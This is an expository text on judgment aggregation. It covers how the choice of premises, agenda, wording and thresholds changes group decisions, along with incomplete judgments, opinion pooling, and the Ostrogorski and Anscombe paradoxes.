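In 1991, the German parliament debated whether to move from Bonn to Berlin. *Decision framing in judgment aggregation* (Cariani, Pauly and Snyder, 2008) simplifies the debate into an example with a committee of three. The parliament and the government, both now in Bonn, must each sit in one of the two cities. Member 1 wants to move both, Member 2 only the parliament, and Member 3 only the government.

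| | Move the parliament? | Move the government? | Keep the two in the same city? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the committee treats the first two questions as its premises, the premise-based procedure leads it to move both institutions. But any two of the three answers determine the third, so the committee could just as well use the first and last questions as premises. A majority wants to move the parliament and a majority is willing to separate the two institutions, so the parliament moves and the government stays. The proposal to move both fails, although no member has changed their mind. If the committee uses the second and last questions instead, only the government moves. Each pair of premises leads to a different member's position.

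If the committee votes once on whether to move both institutions, the proposal fails by two to one, whichever premises the committee prefers. The result does not determine what should happen instead.

### Rules that ignore the choice of premises

Cariani and colleagues call a rule *translation invariant* if a change of premises never changes its decision. A translation restates every possible position in terms of the new premises. Member 3, for example, answers "no, yes" about the parliament and the government, but "no, no" about the parliament and keeping the two together. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the members' positions, τ a translation and F the rule. F is translation invariant if, for every translation and every profile,

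F(τ(v₁), …, τ(vₙ)) = τ(F(v₁, …, vₙ)).

In other words, the group gets the same decision whether it restates the members' positions before combining them or restates the result afterwards.

Cariani and colleagues prove that only *sectarian* rules pass this test, provided there are at least two more possible positions than members. A sectarian rule groups members with identical positions, picks one group based only on who belongs to each, and adopts that group's position. Plurality voting on whole positions is an example, if ties go to the group containing the member who comes first on a fixed list. Ten yes-or-no premises allow 1,024 positions, so the theorem covers any group of up to 1,022 people. It doesn't cover the Berlin committee, which has three members and only four positions. The committee could use an invariant rule that isn't sectarian, such as adopting the one position nobody holds,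 which is to leave both institutions in Bonn.

The proof shows why, with a larger agenda, the group must adopt a position that some member holds. Suppose the group adopts a position that no member holds, and there is a second position that no member holds either. A translation can swap these two positions and leave the rest unchanged. The members' positions stay the same, so the rule must give the same result, but this contradicts invariance, which requires the result to change to the second position.

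Sectarian rules are not anonymous. If all the members disagree, such a rule can choose between them only by who they are. If it follows Ada, and she and Ben swap positions, the result changes even though the group contains the same positions as before. Every sectarian rule except dictatorship also gives some members a chance to gain by misreporting their views, so a group that avoids a fight over the premises may get tactical voting instead.

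Cariani and colleagues blame the loss of anonymity on the need to break ties. If a group may leave questions open, it can accept the most popular position or, when several tie, only what they have in common. This rule is anonymous and translation invariant. On the Berlin committee, three positions tie with one supporter each. All three imply that at least one institution should move, so the committee accepts only that. The result represents the members' views accurately, but it doesn't settle which institutions should move.

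Counting whole positions also ignores how similar they are. Suppose eleven people answer ten unconnected questions. Three of them say no to everything, and each of the other eight says yes to all but one, with a different exception each time. The group then answers no to all ten questions, because no other set of answers has more than one supporter, although at least seven members said yes to each question. Cariani and colleagues admit that such rules may look too "holistic". They suggest applying the rules separately to small sets of related questions, but this would protect the group only against rewording within each set.

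One objection is that many issues have natural premises, so a rule need not give the same result under every strange restatement. In a similar debate in the philosophy of science, David Miller argued in 1974 against measuring how close a false theory is to the truth by counting the basic statements it gets wrong, because restating the theory changes the count. Some philosophers answer that certain properties are natural kinds and that theories should use them as their basic terms. Cariani and colleagues see no reason to expect every group decision to have a privileged formulation of this kind. For example, whether to keep the parliament and the government together is as simple a question as where to put either of them.

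Their reply works for the Berlin case but not for the contract case. The law makes a contract and a breach the conditions for liability, and no lawyer would ask the judges to vote on whether the two are "both true or both false". Cariani and colleagues can accept this, since they want invariance mainly for groups that cannot agree on how to frame a question and have nobody with the authority to frame it for them.

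### Listing the same thing twice

The distance-based procedure picks the consistent judgment set with the fewest disagreements. It does not need premises, but its result depends on how often each matter appears on the agenda. In the contract case, it produced a tie between the three judges' sets. Suppose a clerk lists the conclusion twice, as "the defendant is liable" and "the defendant owes damages", or lists each premise twice. The table gives the total number of disagreements.

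| Possible judgment of the court | Everything once | Conclusion twice | Each premise twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liable | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Contract, no breach, not liable | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| No contract, breach, not liable | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| No contract, no breach, not liable | 5 | 6 | 9 |

The court has to overturn one of its three majorities to avoid a contradiction, and listing an item twice doubles the number of votes it must overrule to overturn the majority on that item. If the conclusion appears twice, both winning sets reject liability. If each premise appears twice, the defendant is liable. A party could repeat a premise less obviously by splitting "there was a contract" into "there was an offer" and "the other side accepted it". If the judges give the same answer to both halves, the premise counts double.

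Duddy and Piggins (2012), in *A measure of distance between judgment sets*, avoid this problem by counting coherent changes of mind, because a judge who changes her mind about liability changes her answer to both copies at once. The choice of measure can matter even without repeated items. In one of their examples, two people accept both premises, two accept only the first and three accept only the second. The group rejects the conclusion and the first premise, despite the narrow majority for that premise, if we count propositions, but accepts both premises and the conclusion if we count coherent changes.

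However, their measure can give a different result when the premises change. If the Berlin committee's agenda consists of moving the parliament, moving the government and moving both, the result is to move both. If "keep the two together" replaces "move the government", the result is to move only the parliament. Cariani and colleagues prove that every measure of distance has this weakness unless it treats any two different positions as equally far apart.

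### Adding an unrelated question

A less demanding requirement is that a rule's decision on one matter should not change because the group also votes on something unrelated. Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016), in *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, consider agendas that divide into two parts, where any consistent answers to one part are consistent with any consistent answers to the other. A rule satisfies *agenda separability* if applying it to the whole agenda gives the same result as applying it to each part and combining the results. Every rule that satisfies independence and always gives a single result meets this requirement, as do several rules that violate independence.

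One rule that fails is to choose the judgment set whose largest disagreement with any single member is smallest. In the contract case, this again produces a tie between the three judges' sets. Suppose the court adds an unrelated appeal, which Judges 1 and 2 would allow and Judge 3 would dismiss. The only winning set now allows the appeal and adopts Judge 3's view that there was a breach but no contract. Because Judge 3 loses on the appeal, adopting his view of the contract case keeps his total disagreement down. This effect may be intended in a rule designed to leave no member too unhappy, but the defendant in the contract case can fairly question why an unrelated appeal should affect his case.

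The distance-based procedure passes the test because it adds up disagreements, and the totals for unrelated matters do not affect each other. Its result still changes when an item appears twice, because the copy is related to the original. Lang and colleagues also define a stricter test in which the two parts of the agenda may share some propositions, and the distance-based procedure fails it.

One of the rules they show to pass it is the *ranked agenda rule*, which accepts propositions in order of their support and skips any that contradict those already accepted. Repetition also affects this rule less, because a second copy has the same support as the first and cannot add a new result. Repetition can still shift the odds if the group breaks ties by lot. In the contract case, all three majorities are two to one, so the court overturns whichever comes last in the draw. The plaintiff therefore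 has a one-in-three chance of winning, which falls to one in six if "not liable" appears twice.

### Positive and negative wording

Wording can also affect which procedure people prefer. Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, showed 260 adults a table in which seven experts had assessed an employee. Four experts thought the employee was competent and four thought he was motivated, but only two thought he was both. The participants read and rated an argument for counting each quality separately and another for counting the experts who thought he had both. They then decided whether the employee was "competent and motivated". After two short unrelated tasks, they did the same with an identical table about whether an employee was "incompetent and unmotivated".

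A second experiment, with 244 other people, replaced "and" with "or". Three experts accepted each quality and five accepted at least one, so this time separate votes led to "no" and a single vote on the combination led to "yes".

| Question | Procedure that leads to "yes" | "Yes" with positive words | "Yes" with negative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both qualities? | separate votes | 61% | 45% |
| At least one quality? | one vote on the combination | 57% | 44% |

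In all four versions, most participants chose the result that favoured the employee, although this meant switching procedures between tables with the same numbers. Their ratings of the two arguments moved in the same direction, but by an average of less than 0.4 points on a scale from −2 to +2. All the participants saw the positive version first. Bonnefon thinks the order is unlikely to explain the results, but he did not vary it.

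Changing procedures in this way can be reasonable, because the two procedures lead to different mistakes and a person may think it worse to call a good employee incompetent than to miss a bad one. List recommended a similar choice to protect defendants. Bonnefon considers this explanation promising but cannot tell whether his participants reasoned like that or just reacted to the words. The difference matters in practice because people who know which mistake they want to avoid, unlike people who react automatically, can stick to a procedure when somebody rewords the question.

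### Who sets the agenda

*Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) gives an example in which the chair of a central bank's three-member board wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that two members disagree. The chair removes the question about prices and instead asks whether the economy will grow and whether growth would bring inflation. Member 1 says yes to both. Member 2 expects no growth but agrees that growth would bring inflation, and Member 3 expects growth without inflation. Both propositions pass by two votes to one, and together they imply that prices will rise.

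Under majority voting, the answer to a question that stays on the agenda does not depend on which other questions are asked. The chair can still influence the answer about prices by leaving that question off the agenda and letting the board infer the answer. Dietrich proves that when the agenda contains more than one issue, only a dictatorial rule or one that always gives the same result can also keep implied answers from changing with the agenda.

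He also considers a weaker guarantee, which protects explicit answers and any implied answers that all members share. If the rule must also adopt a judgment set that every member holds, the weaker guarantee still leads to dictatorship on almost all agendas with more than two issues. The exceptions are agendas that run in a single line from specific to general, such as "prices will rise by at most 2 per cent", "by at most 3 per cent" and "by at most 4 per cent". Majority voting works on these agendas because members' answers always satisfy unidimensional alignment.

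No acceptable rule removes the agenda setter's power in general, so groups have to limit it in other ways. The bank's board could let any member demand a direct vote on a conclusion before the bank acts on it. This would stop the chair from hiding the contradiction, though the vote would not resolve it.

Some limits on how referendum questions are worded and divided are legal. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, adopted its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* in 2022. According to PACE, the Council's parliamentary assembly, the Commission began the revision out of concern about referendums that aimed to concentrate power and weaken parliamentary control. The code requires a question to be clear and unbiased, and voters must be able to answer it with yes, no or a blank vote. The parts of a question must also be connected, so that nobody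 has to accept or reject unrelated provisions together. *The Principle of Clarity of the Referendum Question in Europe and in the USA* describes how constitutional courts in Europe and state supreme courts in the United States enforce similar requirements.

The Code forbids combining a specific draft with a general proposal or a question of principle in a single question. The *Revised Code* gives the example of asking voters whether they favour amending the constitution to introduce a presidential system. Many people might say yes to that and no to a particular draft that gives the president power to dissolve parliament. If the ballot combined the two, these voters could not give both answers, and the government could claim support for whichever part it cared about.

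These rules would not have helped the Berlin committee, because all three of its questions are clear, neutral and easy to answer with yes or no. The committee can best protect itself by collecting each member's whole position and working out the result under every pair of premises before announcing any result. The choice of premises does no harm if the results agree. Here they differ, so the members would know that their votes have not settled the matter and that the chair would be settling it for them.

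## Combining answers of unequal detail

A group can collect a complete position from each member only if every member has one. When a town asks residents about a new road and lets them answer in their own words, some will name a route and others will say only that they want a road. The town then has to work out what the less detailed answers imply about questions they don't address, such as the route.

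### Nine residents and one road

Suppose a town can afford one road and has two possible routes, north and south. Of nine residents who write in, two want the northern route, two want the southern route, two write only "build a road", and three want no road.

If a clerk sorts the letters by the answer each resident wrote, "no road" is the most common, with three letters. But the other six residents all want a road, so counting what each answer implies gives a six-to-three majority for building one.

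| Residents | Letter | Build? | North? | South? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "north" | yes (implied) | yes | no (implied) |
| 2 | "south" | yes (implied) | no (implied) | yes |
| 2 | "build a road" | yes | no answer | no answer |
| 3 | "no road" | no | no (implied) | no (implied) |
| Yes to no | | 6–3 | 2–5 | 2–5 |

The second clerk has counted correctly, but the town now wants a road and rejects both routes.

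A yes to a specific proposition implies a yes to any more general one, and a no to a general proposition implies a no to any more specific one. The reverse doesn't hold in either case. For example, residents who reject any road reject both routes, but one who rejects the northern route may still want the southern one. Filling in the implied answers therefore adds votes for general propositions and votes against specific ones. In the table, all four implied yes votes are for Build, and all ten implied no votes are against the routes.

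When supporters of a road divide equally between two routes, the people who want no road decide the vote on each route, even if there is only one of them. If four residents wanted the northern route, four wanted the southern route and one wanted no road, Build would win by eight to one, but each route would lose by five to four.

The two residents who named no route did not cause the contradiction, since the northern route would lose by five to four even if both chose it. But what they meant still matters. They may like both routes equally, know too little to choose, or want an engineer to decide. A clerk who assumes they like both equally could split each of their votes between the routes, which would produce a three-way tie between north, south and no road. It would be better to ask all the road's supporters whether they would accept their less preferred route rather than have no road.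 If they all would, either route would beat no road by six to three. The clerk can't tell this from the letters alone, because a resident who wrote "south" might prefer no road to a northern one.

### Filling in what people have implied

A judgment set is *deductively closed* if it contains every proposition on the agenda that follows from its other members. People may therefore leave a question open unless their other answers settle it. Every complete and consistent set is closed, but so are incomplete sets such as {Build} and the empty set. A resident who writes "build a road, but not in the north" has implicitly accepted the southern route if there are only two routes. The clerk should check that the resident knew this before recording the vote.

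Counting without the implied answers can produce contradictions even on a simple agenda. Suppose three residents write only "north" and two write only "south". If the clerk records nothing else, both routes pass, the northern by three to nil and the southern by two to nil, although the town can build only one. With the implied answers added, the northern route wins by three to two and the southern loses by the same margin. Christoff and Grossi (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, show that adding the implied answers always makes a majority of the votes cast consistent if each person's judgments are consistent and closed and every minimally inconsistent set on the agenda has two members. The result does not cover the agenda with Build and both routes, because Build, not-North and not-South form a minimally inconsistent set of three.

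### How to count people who give no answer

When people can abstain, a group that requires a two-thirds majority has to decide whether that means two-thirds of all members or of those who vote. Terzopoulou (2020), in *Quota Rules for Incomplete Judgments*, distinguishes four kinds of threshold. A proposition may need a fixed number of yes votes, as in the United Nations Security Council, where procedural decisions need nine of the fifteen members. It may need a fixed lead of yes over no, which she suggests many people would have wanted for Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The number of yes votes it needs may depend on how many people vote, as in Swiss referendums, where a proposal needs a majority of the votes cast. Or the lead it needs may depend on how many people vote, as when the Council of the European Union decides by unanimity and a member that abstains does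 not block the decision.

The nine residents show how much depends on this choice.

| A proposition passes with | Build (6–3) | Not north (5–2) | Not south (5–2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than half of the votes cast | passes | passes | passes | contradiction |
| at least six of the nine residents | passes | open | open | a road, route undecided |
| at least 70% of the votes cast | open | passes | passes | no road, by implication |
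| a lead of at least three | passes | passes | passes | contradiction |
| no votes against | open | open | open | nothing decided |

Requiring six of the nine residents and requiring 70 per cent of the votes cast lead to opposite results, although they sound similar. Two residents did not answer the questions about routes. If the clerk ignores them, the five votes against each route are 71 per cent, which meets the 70 per cent requirement, while the 67 per cent for building a road does not. If the clerk counts all nine residents, the same five votes are only 56 per cent, and only building a road has the six votes it needs.

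Terzopoulou gives an example in which far more people abstain. A college can buy fresh fruit from farm A or farm B. Eighty per cent of its board oppose buying from farm B, because of rumours about how it treats animals, and have no view on anything else. The other 20 per cent want fruit on campus, want to buy it from farm B and oppose farm A. If a majority of the votes cast decides each question, the college will offer fruit but buy it from neither farm, because only the 20 per cent vote on the fruit and on farm A. If an answer instead needed the support of more than half the board, the college would reject farm B and leave the other two questions open.

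An earlier section showed that a threshold above two-thirds prevents contradictions among three propositions. This is no longer true if the group counts only the votes cast. Suppose one resident writes "build a road", another "not in the north", and a third "not in the south", and they say nothing else. Everyone who voted on each proposition supports it, so even a rule requiring unanimity among those who answer accepts all three. The guarantee still holds if the threshold is more than two-thirds of all members, which means treating an abstention like a vote against. For the nine residents, that threshold is seven votes, and no proposition gets that many.

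There is also a case for counting only the votes cast. Christoff and Grossi consider rules with thresholds of this kind that treat all propositions alike and favour neither yes nor no. They prove that simple majority leaves the fewest cases undecided among these rules, since it gives an answer unless the votes tie. This is a good reason to use it for unconnected questions, where contradictions cannot occur.

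### What remains of the impossibility theorems

The theorems that led to dictatorship assumed that every voter and the group judge every proposition. Gärdenfors, in *A representation theorem for voting with logical consequences*, calls the demand for complete group judgments "a strong and unnatural assumption". He sees no reason for the group to answer a question if everybody is indifferent about it. He therefore lets both the voters and the group abstain, but requires the judgments of both to be consistent and deductively closed. He also weakens independence, so that the group's answer on a proposition may depend on who rejects it as well as on who accepts it.

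Dictatorship is then no longer the only possibility, but majority voting still fails. A set of voters is *decisive* if the group accepts whatever they all accept. Suppose that any two of three councillors are decisive, and that only Ben accepts Build. On an unrelated question, Ada thinks the library should open on Sundays and Cora thinks it should not.

1. Ada and Ben both accept "the town should build the road or the library should open on Sundays", Ada because of the library and Ben because of the road. The council therefore accepts it.
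2. Ben and Cora both accept "the town should build the road or the library should not open on Sundays", so the council accepts that as well.
3. Together these two propositions imply Build. A council with closed judgments must accept it, although only Ben does.

Independence means that opinions about the library cannot affect the decision on the road, so Ben alone can make the council accept Build. The same argument shows that, for any proposition, the members shared by any two decisive groups are also decisive. Ada belongs to two of the pairs, so she would be decisive by herself. If she accepted the road and Ben rejected it, the council would have to both accept and reject it.

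To avoid this, all decisive groups must share at least one member. Gärdenfors concludes that there is a smallest decisive group, an oligarchy, and that if the rule treats all voters alike, this group contains everybody, so only a unanimous vote guarantees that a proposition is accepted.

His proof needs an unrelated proposition for every proposition on the agenda, so the agenda must be infinite. Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, remove this requirement. Their theorem applies to any path-connected agenda that also meets the condition about negating two members, such as the agenda of a road and its two routes. If a rule works for every profile of consistent and closed judgments, respects unanimity, satisfies the weaker form of independence and gives closed results, the group accepts exactly the propositions that all the oligarchs accept. Dokow and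 Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions*, likewise show that the agendas that lead to dictatorship without abstentions lead to oligarchy with them.

If all nine residents are oligarchs, the town accepts nothing. Even if eight residents supported the road and the ninth had no opinion, the town could not accept Build, because the undecided resident has a veto. Dietrich and List conclude that a group gains little by allowing abstentions, and they would rather give up independence.

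GarcíaBermejo (2006), in *Aggregating judgments by the majority method*, proposes giving up some of the logical demands instead. He compares a divided group to an uncertain person, not to one who is sure of everything, as in the theorems. An uncertain judge can reasonably think that there was probably a contract and probably a breach, but probably not both. On this view, a majority for a proposition shows only that the group holds it more firmly than its negation, and such judgments need not meet the usual standard of consistency. This describes a divided group well, but it doesn't help the town, which can't build its road if it rejects both the north and the south as sites.

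### Whether fewer answers should count for more

A person who answers only one question may have thought about it harder than someone who answers them all. In *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, Terzopoulou and Endriss calculate how much more that answer should count. In their example, a committee will hire Alice if and only if two of her papers are both excellent. The committee has a day to decide, and Professor 1 spends it on one paper while the other two professors read both.

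| | Paper 1 excellent? | Paper 2 excellent? |
|---|---|---|
| Professor 1 | yes | no answer |
| Professor 2 | no | yes |
| Professor 3 | no | yes |

Let q be the probability that someone who judges one paper is right about it, and p the lower probability that someone who judges two papers is right about each. Both are above one half. Suppose p is 0.6 and q is 0.8, and that each paper is as likely to be excellent as not. If Paper 1 is excellent, the probability that Professor 1 is right and the other two are wrong is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128. If it is not excellent, the probability of the same three answers is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072. Paper 1 is therefore more likely to be excellent than not, even though Professor 1 is outvoted, and the committee should hire Alice.

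In general, each answer should have the weight

log(q/(1 − q)) from a person who judged one premise, and log(p/(1 − p)) from a person who judged both.

The committee then follows the premise-based procedure with these weights. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that if people report honestly and err independently, no other rule is more likely to reach the right conclusion. With p at 0.6, Professor 1 outweighs her two colleagues combined only if q is above about 0.69. If q is 0.65, they outweigh her and Alice does not get the job.

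The extra weight depends on the time Professor 1 saved by reading one paper. It does not apply to the residents who wrote only "build a road", because a short letter may reflect a lack of interest rather than a day's study. Accuracy also does not justify unequal weights on questions about what people want. If residents are deciding which route they would prefer to live beside, a resident with no preference about the route should not get a larger say on whether to build.

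Weights of this kind can also tempt people to withhold answers. Suppose Professor 2 wants the committee to agree with her on both papers. If she reports only her no on Paper 1, the committee will assume that she read nothing else and give her the same weight as Professor 1. Her vote and Professor 3's are then enough to reject Paper 1. Professor 3 still supports Paper 2, so the committee now agrees with Professor 2 on both papers.

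Terzopoulou and Endriss find that people who want the group to agree with their own judgments may gain by misreporting them if they choose which questions to answer, but not if the group assigns the questions. Those who only want the group to be right have no reason to misreport in either case. People who want to be seen agreeing with the group do best by answering honestly as long as they don't know the others' answers, which is a reason to collect answers before showing anyone the results.

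A group that assigns the questions must also decide whether to divide them up. Suppose each of four people is right about a premise with probability p = 0.6 when judging both premises, and with probability q when concentrating on one. If all four judge both premises and settle ties by lot, the group is right about each premise with probability 0.648. If two people judge each premise, that probability is q, so dividing the work is better if q is above 0.648. The best division depends on the size of the group and on how much accuracy people lose by judging both premises.

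### Labels within labels

People who label photographs also choose how specific to be, so one may write "terrier" and another "dog". An ordinary count treats these as rival answers, although "dog" is true whenever "terrier" is. *Crowdsourced Truth Discovery in the Presence of Hierarchies for Knowledge Fusion* (Jung, Kim and Shim, 2019) avoids this by giving each source three probabilities instead of one: that its answer is exactly right, right but too general, or wrong.

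This simplified calculation uses invented figures. A blurred photograph shows a terrier, a poodle, a Siamese cat or a Persian cat, each equally likely in advance. Labellers may name a breed or write only "dog" or "cat". Each labeller names the correct breed with probability 0.5, gives the correct general label with probability 0.3, and gives each of the four wrong labels with probability 0.05. Two people write "dog", one writes "terrier" and two write "Siamese".

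| If the animal is a | Probability of the five labels | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| terrier | 0.3² × 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.0001125 | 72% |
| Siamese | 0.05² × 0.05 × 0.5² = 0.0000313 | 20% |
| poodle | 0.3² × 0.05 × 0.05² = 0.0000113 | 7% |
| Persian | 0.05⁵ = 0.0000003 | under 1% |

Among the labels that name a breed, "Siamese" has two votes and "terrier" has one. The calculation still favours the terrier, because each "dog" label is six times as likely for a terrier as for a Siamese. But "dog" is just as likely for a poodle, so it does not help choose between dog breeds. A general label supports a specific one only against alternatives that the general label excludes.

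In practice nobody knows the labellers' probabilities in advance. The algorithm starts with a guess at them, calculates the likely answer for every photograph, and uses those answers to estimate how often each labeller is exact, too general or wrong. It repeats both steps with the new estimates until they stop changing much. For this photograph, it counts a label of "dog" as about 0.8 of a correct general answer and 0.2 of a wrong one. If it treated every label except the exact one as an error, it would learn to give less weight to careful people who stop at "dog" when they cannot see the breed.

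This method assumes the photograph has a correct label at the finest level of detail, but a resident who writes "build a road" may have no route in mind.

### Accurate answers and informative ones

How much detail people give depends on both what they know and how helpful they want to be. A general answer is more likely to be true but less useful, so people may risk an error to say something specific. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) asked people to compare two estimates of what the United States government spent on education in 1987, "18 to 20 billion dollars" and "20 to 40 billion dollars". The true figure was 22.5 billion. Most people preferred the narrower estimate, although only the wider one was correct.

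Yaniv and Foster describe this trade-off with a simple formula. Let t be the true value, m the middle of the estimated range, g its width, and a the importance of being informative. A lower score is better:

score = |t − m|/g + a × ln g.

The first part measures the error relative to the width of the range, and the second penalises width. For the narrow estimate, the relative error is 3.5/2 = 1.75 and ln 2 is about 0.69. For the wide one, the relative error is 7.5/20 = 0.375 and ln 20 is about 3.0. The narrow estimate therefore scores better whenever a is above about 0.6.

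A group that collects such answers should not take detail as a sign of confidence. Someone who names a breed may be sure of it, or may think that "dog" would be unhelpful. Telling labellers how their answers will be scored can help distinguish these cases. Suppose they earn one point for the correct breed and half a point for a correct "dog". A labeller who is certain that the animal is a dog will score better on average by naming the breed only if she is more than 50 per cent sure of it, so her label indicates something about her confidence. It would not if both labels earned the same, because she would always write "dog", or if only the exact breed earned points, because she would always guess one.

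### Probabilities at two levels

People can avoid choosing a single level of detail by giving probabilities. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) notes that a general theory of aggregation can cover degrees of belief as well as yes-or-no judgments, but the paper leaves open which method suits a group whose questions differ in detail.

Suppose two forecasters consider whether a town will build a road in the north (A1), a road in the south (A2), or no road (B). Both give a probability of 0.5 to a road being built (A), but they disagree about the route. *Linear averaging* takes the ordinary average of their probabilities for each outcome. *Geometric averaging* multiplies their two probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

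| | A1 | A2 | B | A (A1 or A2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Geometric average | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

If the forecasters merge A1 and A2 into A before averaging, both methods give A a probability of 0.5. Linear averaging gives the same result if they merge afterwards, but geometric averaging gives 0.44. The geometric average of 0.4 and 0.1 is only 0.2, so the forecasters' disagreement about the route lowers the probability of each route, but not of B, on which they agree. In an extreme case, one forecaster gives A1 and B 0.5 each, and the other gives A2 and B 0.5 each. Geometric averaging then rules out a road, although both forecasters give it a probability of 0.5. With geometric averaging, whoever defines the outcomes can therefore make one look less likely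 by dividing it into finer ones.

In *Marginalization and Linear Opinion Pools*, McConway (1981) proved that linear averaging is essentially the only way to avoid this. Suppose there are at least three possible outcomes, and that merging outcomes before or after pooling must always give the same result. Suppose also that the group gives an event a probability of zero if every member does. The group's probability must then be a weighted average,

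P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A),

with weights that are never negative, add up to 1, and stay the same for every event.

A group can merge all outcomes into "A" and "not A" before pooling, so its probability for A can depend only on its members' probabilities for A. Let g be the function that combines them. If X and Y exclude each other, the probability of "X or Y" must be the sum of their separate probabilities, for the group as well as for each member. So g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y), where x and y list the members' probabilities for X and Y. Since g must also stay between 0 and 1, it can only be a weighted sum. The restriction to members' probabilities for A resembles independence for yes-or-no judgments, but it allows equal weights, whereas independence led to dictatorship or oligarchy.

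Linear averaging also has drawbacks. One is that the result can depend on whether the forecasters average before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both forecasters learn that the southern route is impossible. Forecaster 1 now gives the northern road 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 and Forecaster 2 gives it 0.1/0.6 = 0.17, which average 0.31. But if they average first and then rule out the southern route, they get 0.25/0.75 = 0.33. Geometric averaging gives 0.29 in either order. A panel that expects to revise its forecast on shared evidence therefore has a reason to prefer geometric averaging, provided it fixes the list of outcomes in advance.

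Linear averaging can also make events dependent when every member considers them independent. If one person assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of two premises and another assigns 0.1 to each, and both consider the premises independent, their probabilities that both premises are true are 0.81 and 0.01. Averaging gives each premise a probability of 0.5 and both together 0.41, rather than the 0.25 that independence would require.

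If the group has to turn its probabilities back into yes-or-no answers, the discursive dilemma returns. If each judge in the contract case is certain of their view, the average probability is two-thirds for the contract, two-thirds for the breach and one-third for both. These figures are coherent, but a court that accepts any proposition with an average probability above one half will again find a contract and a breach and reject liability.

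Averaging also fails to solve the problem of unequal detail when some people give probabilities only for the general outcome. Suppose a third forecaster gives the road (A) a probability of 0.1 but gives no probabilities for the two routes (A1 and A2). The average for A across all three forecasters is 0.37, but the averages for A1 and A2 across the two who answered are 0.25 each, which add up to 0.5. The group can restore coherence by using all three forecasts for A and only the first two for how A divides between the routes. Each route then gets about 0.18. If the group publishes these figures, it should add that only two of its three members gave probabilities for the routes.

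## Voting on packages and on single issues

A political party offers voters a package of policies. Someone who likes its tax policy but dislikes its plans for schools and transport can only vote for or against the party as a whole. If the same voters decided each issue separately, they could reject the winning party's position on every issue.

### The Ostrogorski and Anscombe paradoxes

Suppose two parties, X and Y, disagree about taxes, schools and transport. Five voters care equally about the three issues, and each votes for the party they agree with on at least two.

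| | Taxes | Schools | Transport | Party chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Y | X | X | X |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| Voter 3 | X | X | Y | X |
| Voter 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Voter 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y (3–2) | Y (3–2) | Y (3–2) | X (3–2) |

Party X wins the election, although a majority prefers Party Y's position on every issue. This is the *Ostrogorski paradox*. It arises here because each of Party X's three supporters disagrees with the party on a different issue, which gives Party Y the one extra vote it needs to win each issue. According to *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018), Ostrogorski criticised party-based representation in a 1902 treatise, and Rae and Daudt named the paradox after him in 1976.

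Now suppose there are no parties and the five people vote directly on the issues. Position Y wins all three votes, so Voters 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two issues out of three. A majority of voters can therefore lose on a majority of issues, which is called *Anscombe's paradox* after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who described it in 1976. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, point out that these voters would reject their own decisions if they voted on them as a package. YYY (position Y on taxes, schools and transport) would lose to XXX by three votes to two.

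The same table therefore supports objections to both parties and referendums. Voting on each issue satisfies more opinions, since YYY matches nine of the voters' fifteen answers and XXX matches only six. But six of those nine answers belong to Voters 4 and 5, the only two who get most of what they want from YYY. XXX gives the other three voters most of what they want.

Which result is fairer depends partly on how much each issue matters to each voter. If Voter 1 cares more about taxes than about schools and transport together, she will vote for Party Y, and Party Y will win the election too. Weighting answers by importance does not always remove the conflict, though. Suppose nine residents want a new road and give it 80 per cent of their total weight, while ten oppose it and give it 60 per cent. The road wins the weighted vote by 7.2 to 6. But the ten opponents would vote down any package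 that included it, because it matters more to them than everything else combined. Baharav and colleagues use cases like this to show that, when voters weight issues differently, every package that survives a vote can be far from the weighted majorities' positions.

### The rule of three-fourths

Anscombe's paradox, in which a majority of voters lose on a majority of issues, cannot occur if the winning sides contain at least three-quarters of the voters on average across all the issues. Carl Wagner proved this in 1983, as Laffond and Lainé (2011) report in *Unanimity and the Anscombe's paradox*.

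The proof is a count of losing answers. If n people vote on k issues, they give nk answers. When the winning sides average at least three-quarters of the vote, at most nk/4 of these answers are on the losing side. But Anscombe's paradox occurs only if more than n/2 people each lose on more than k/2 issues, which would require more than n/2 × k/2 = nk/4 losing answers. In the table, six of the fifteen answers are on the losing side. This is 40 per cent, which is above the one-quarter limit, so the paradox is possible.

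A slightly lower average majority would not rule out the paradox. With 101 voters and 101 issues, 51 people could each lose on 51 issues while the other 50 win on every issue. The losing answers, spread evenly over the issues, would make up 25.5 per cent of all answers, so the average majority would be 74.5 per cent.

Wagner generalised the rule in *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox*. If the winning sides average at least a fraction 1 − αβ of the voters, at most a fraction β of the voters can lose on more than a fraction α of the issues. For example, an average of 90 per cent ensures that at most a fifth of the voters lose on more than half the issues, but a body that decides most questions by 55 to 45 has no such guarantee.

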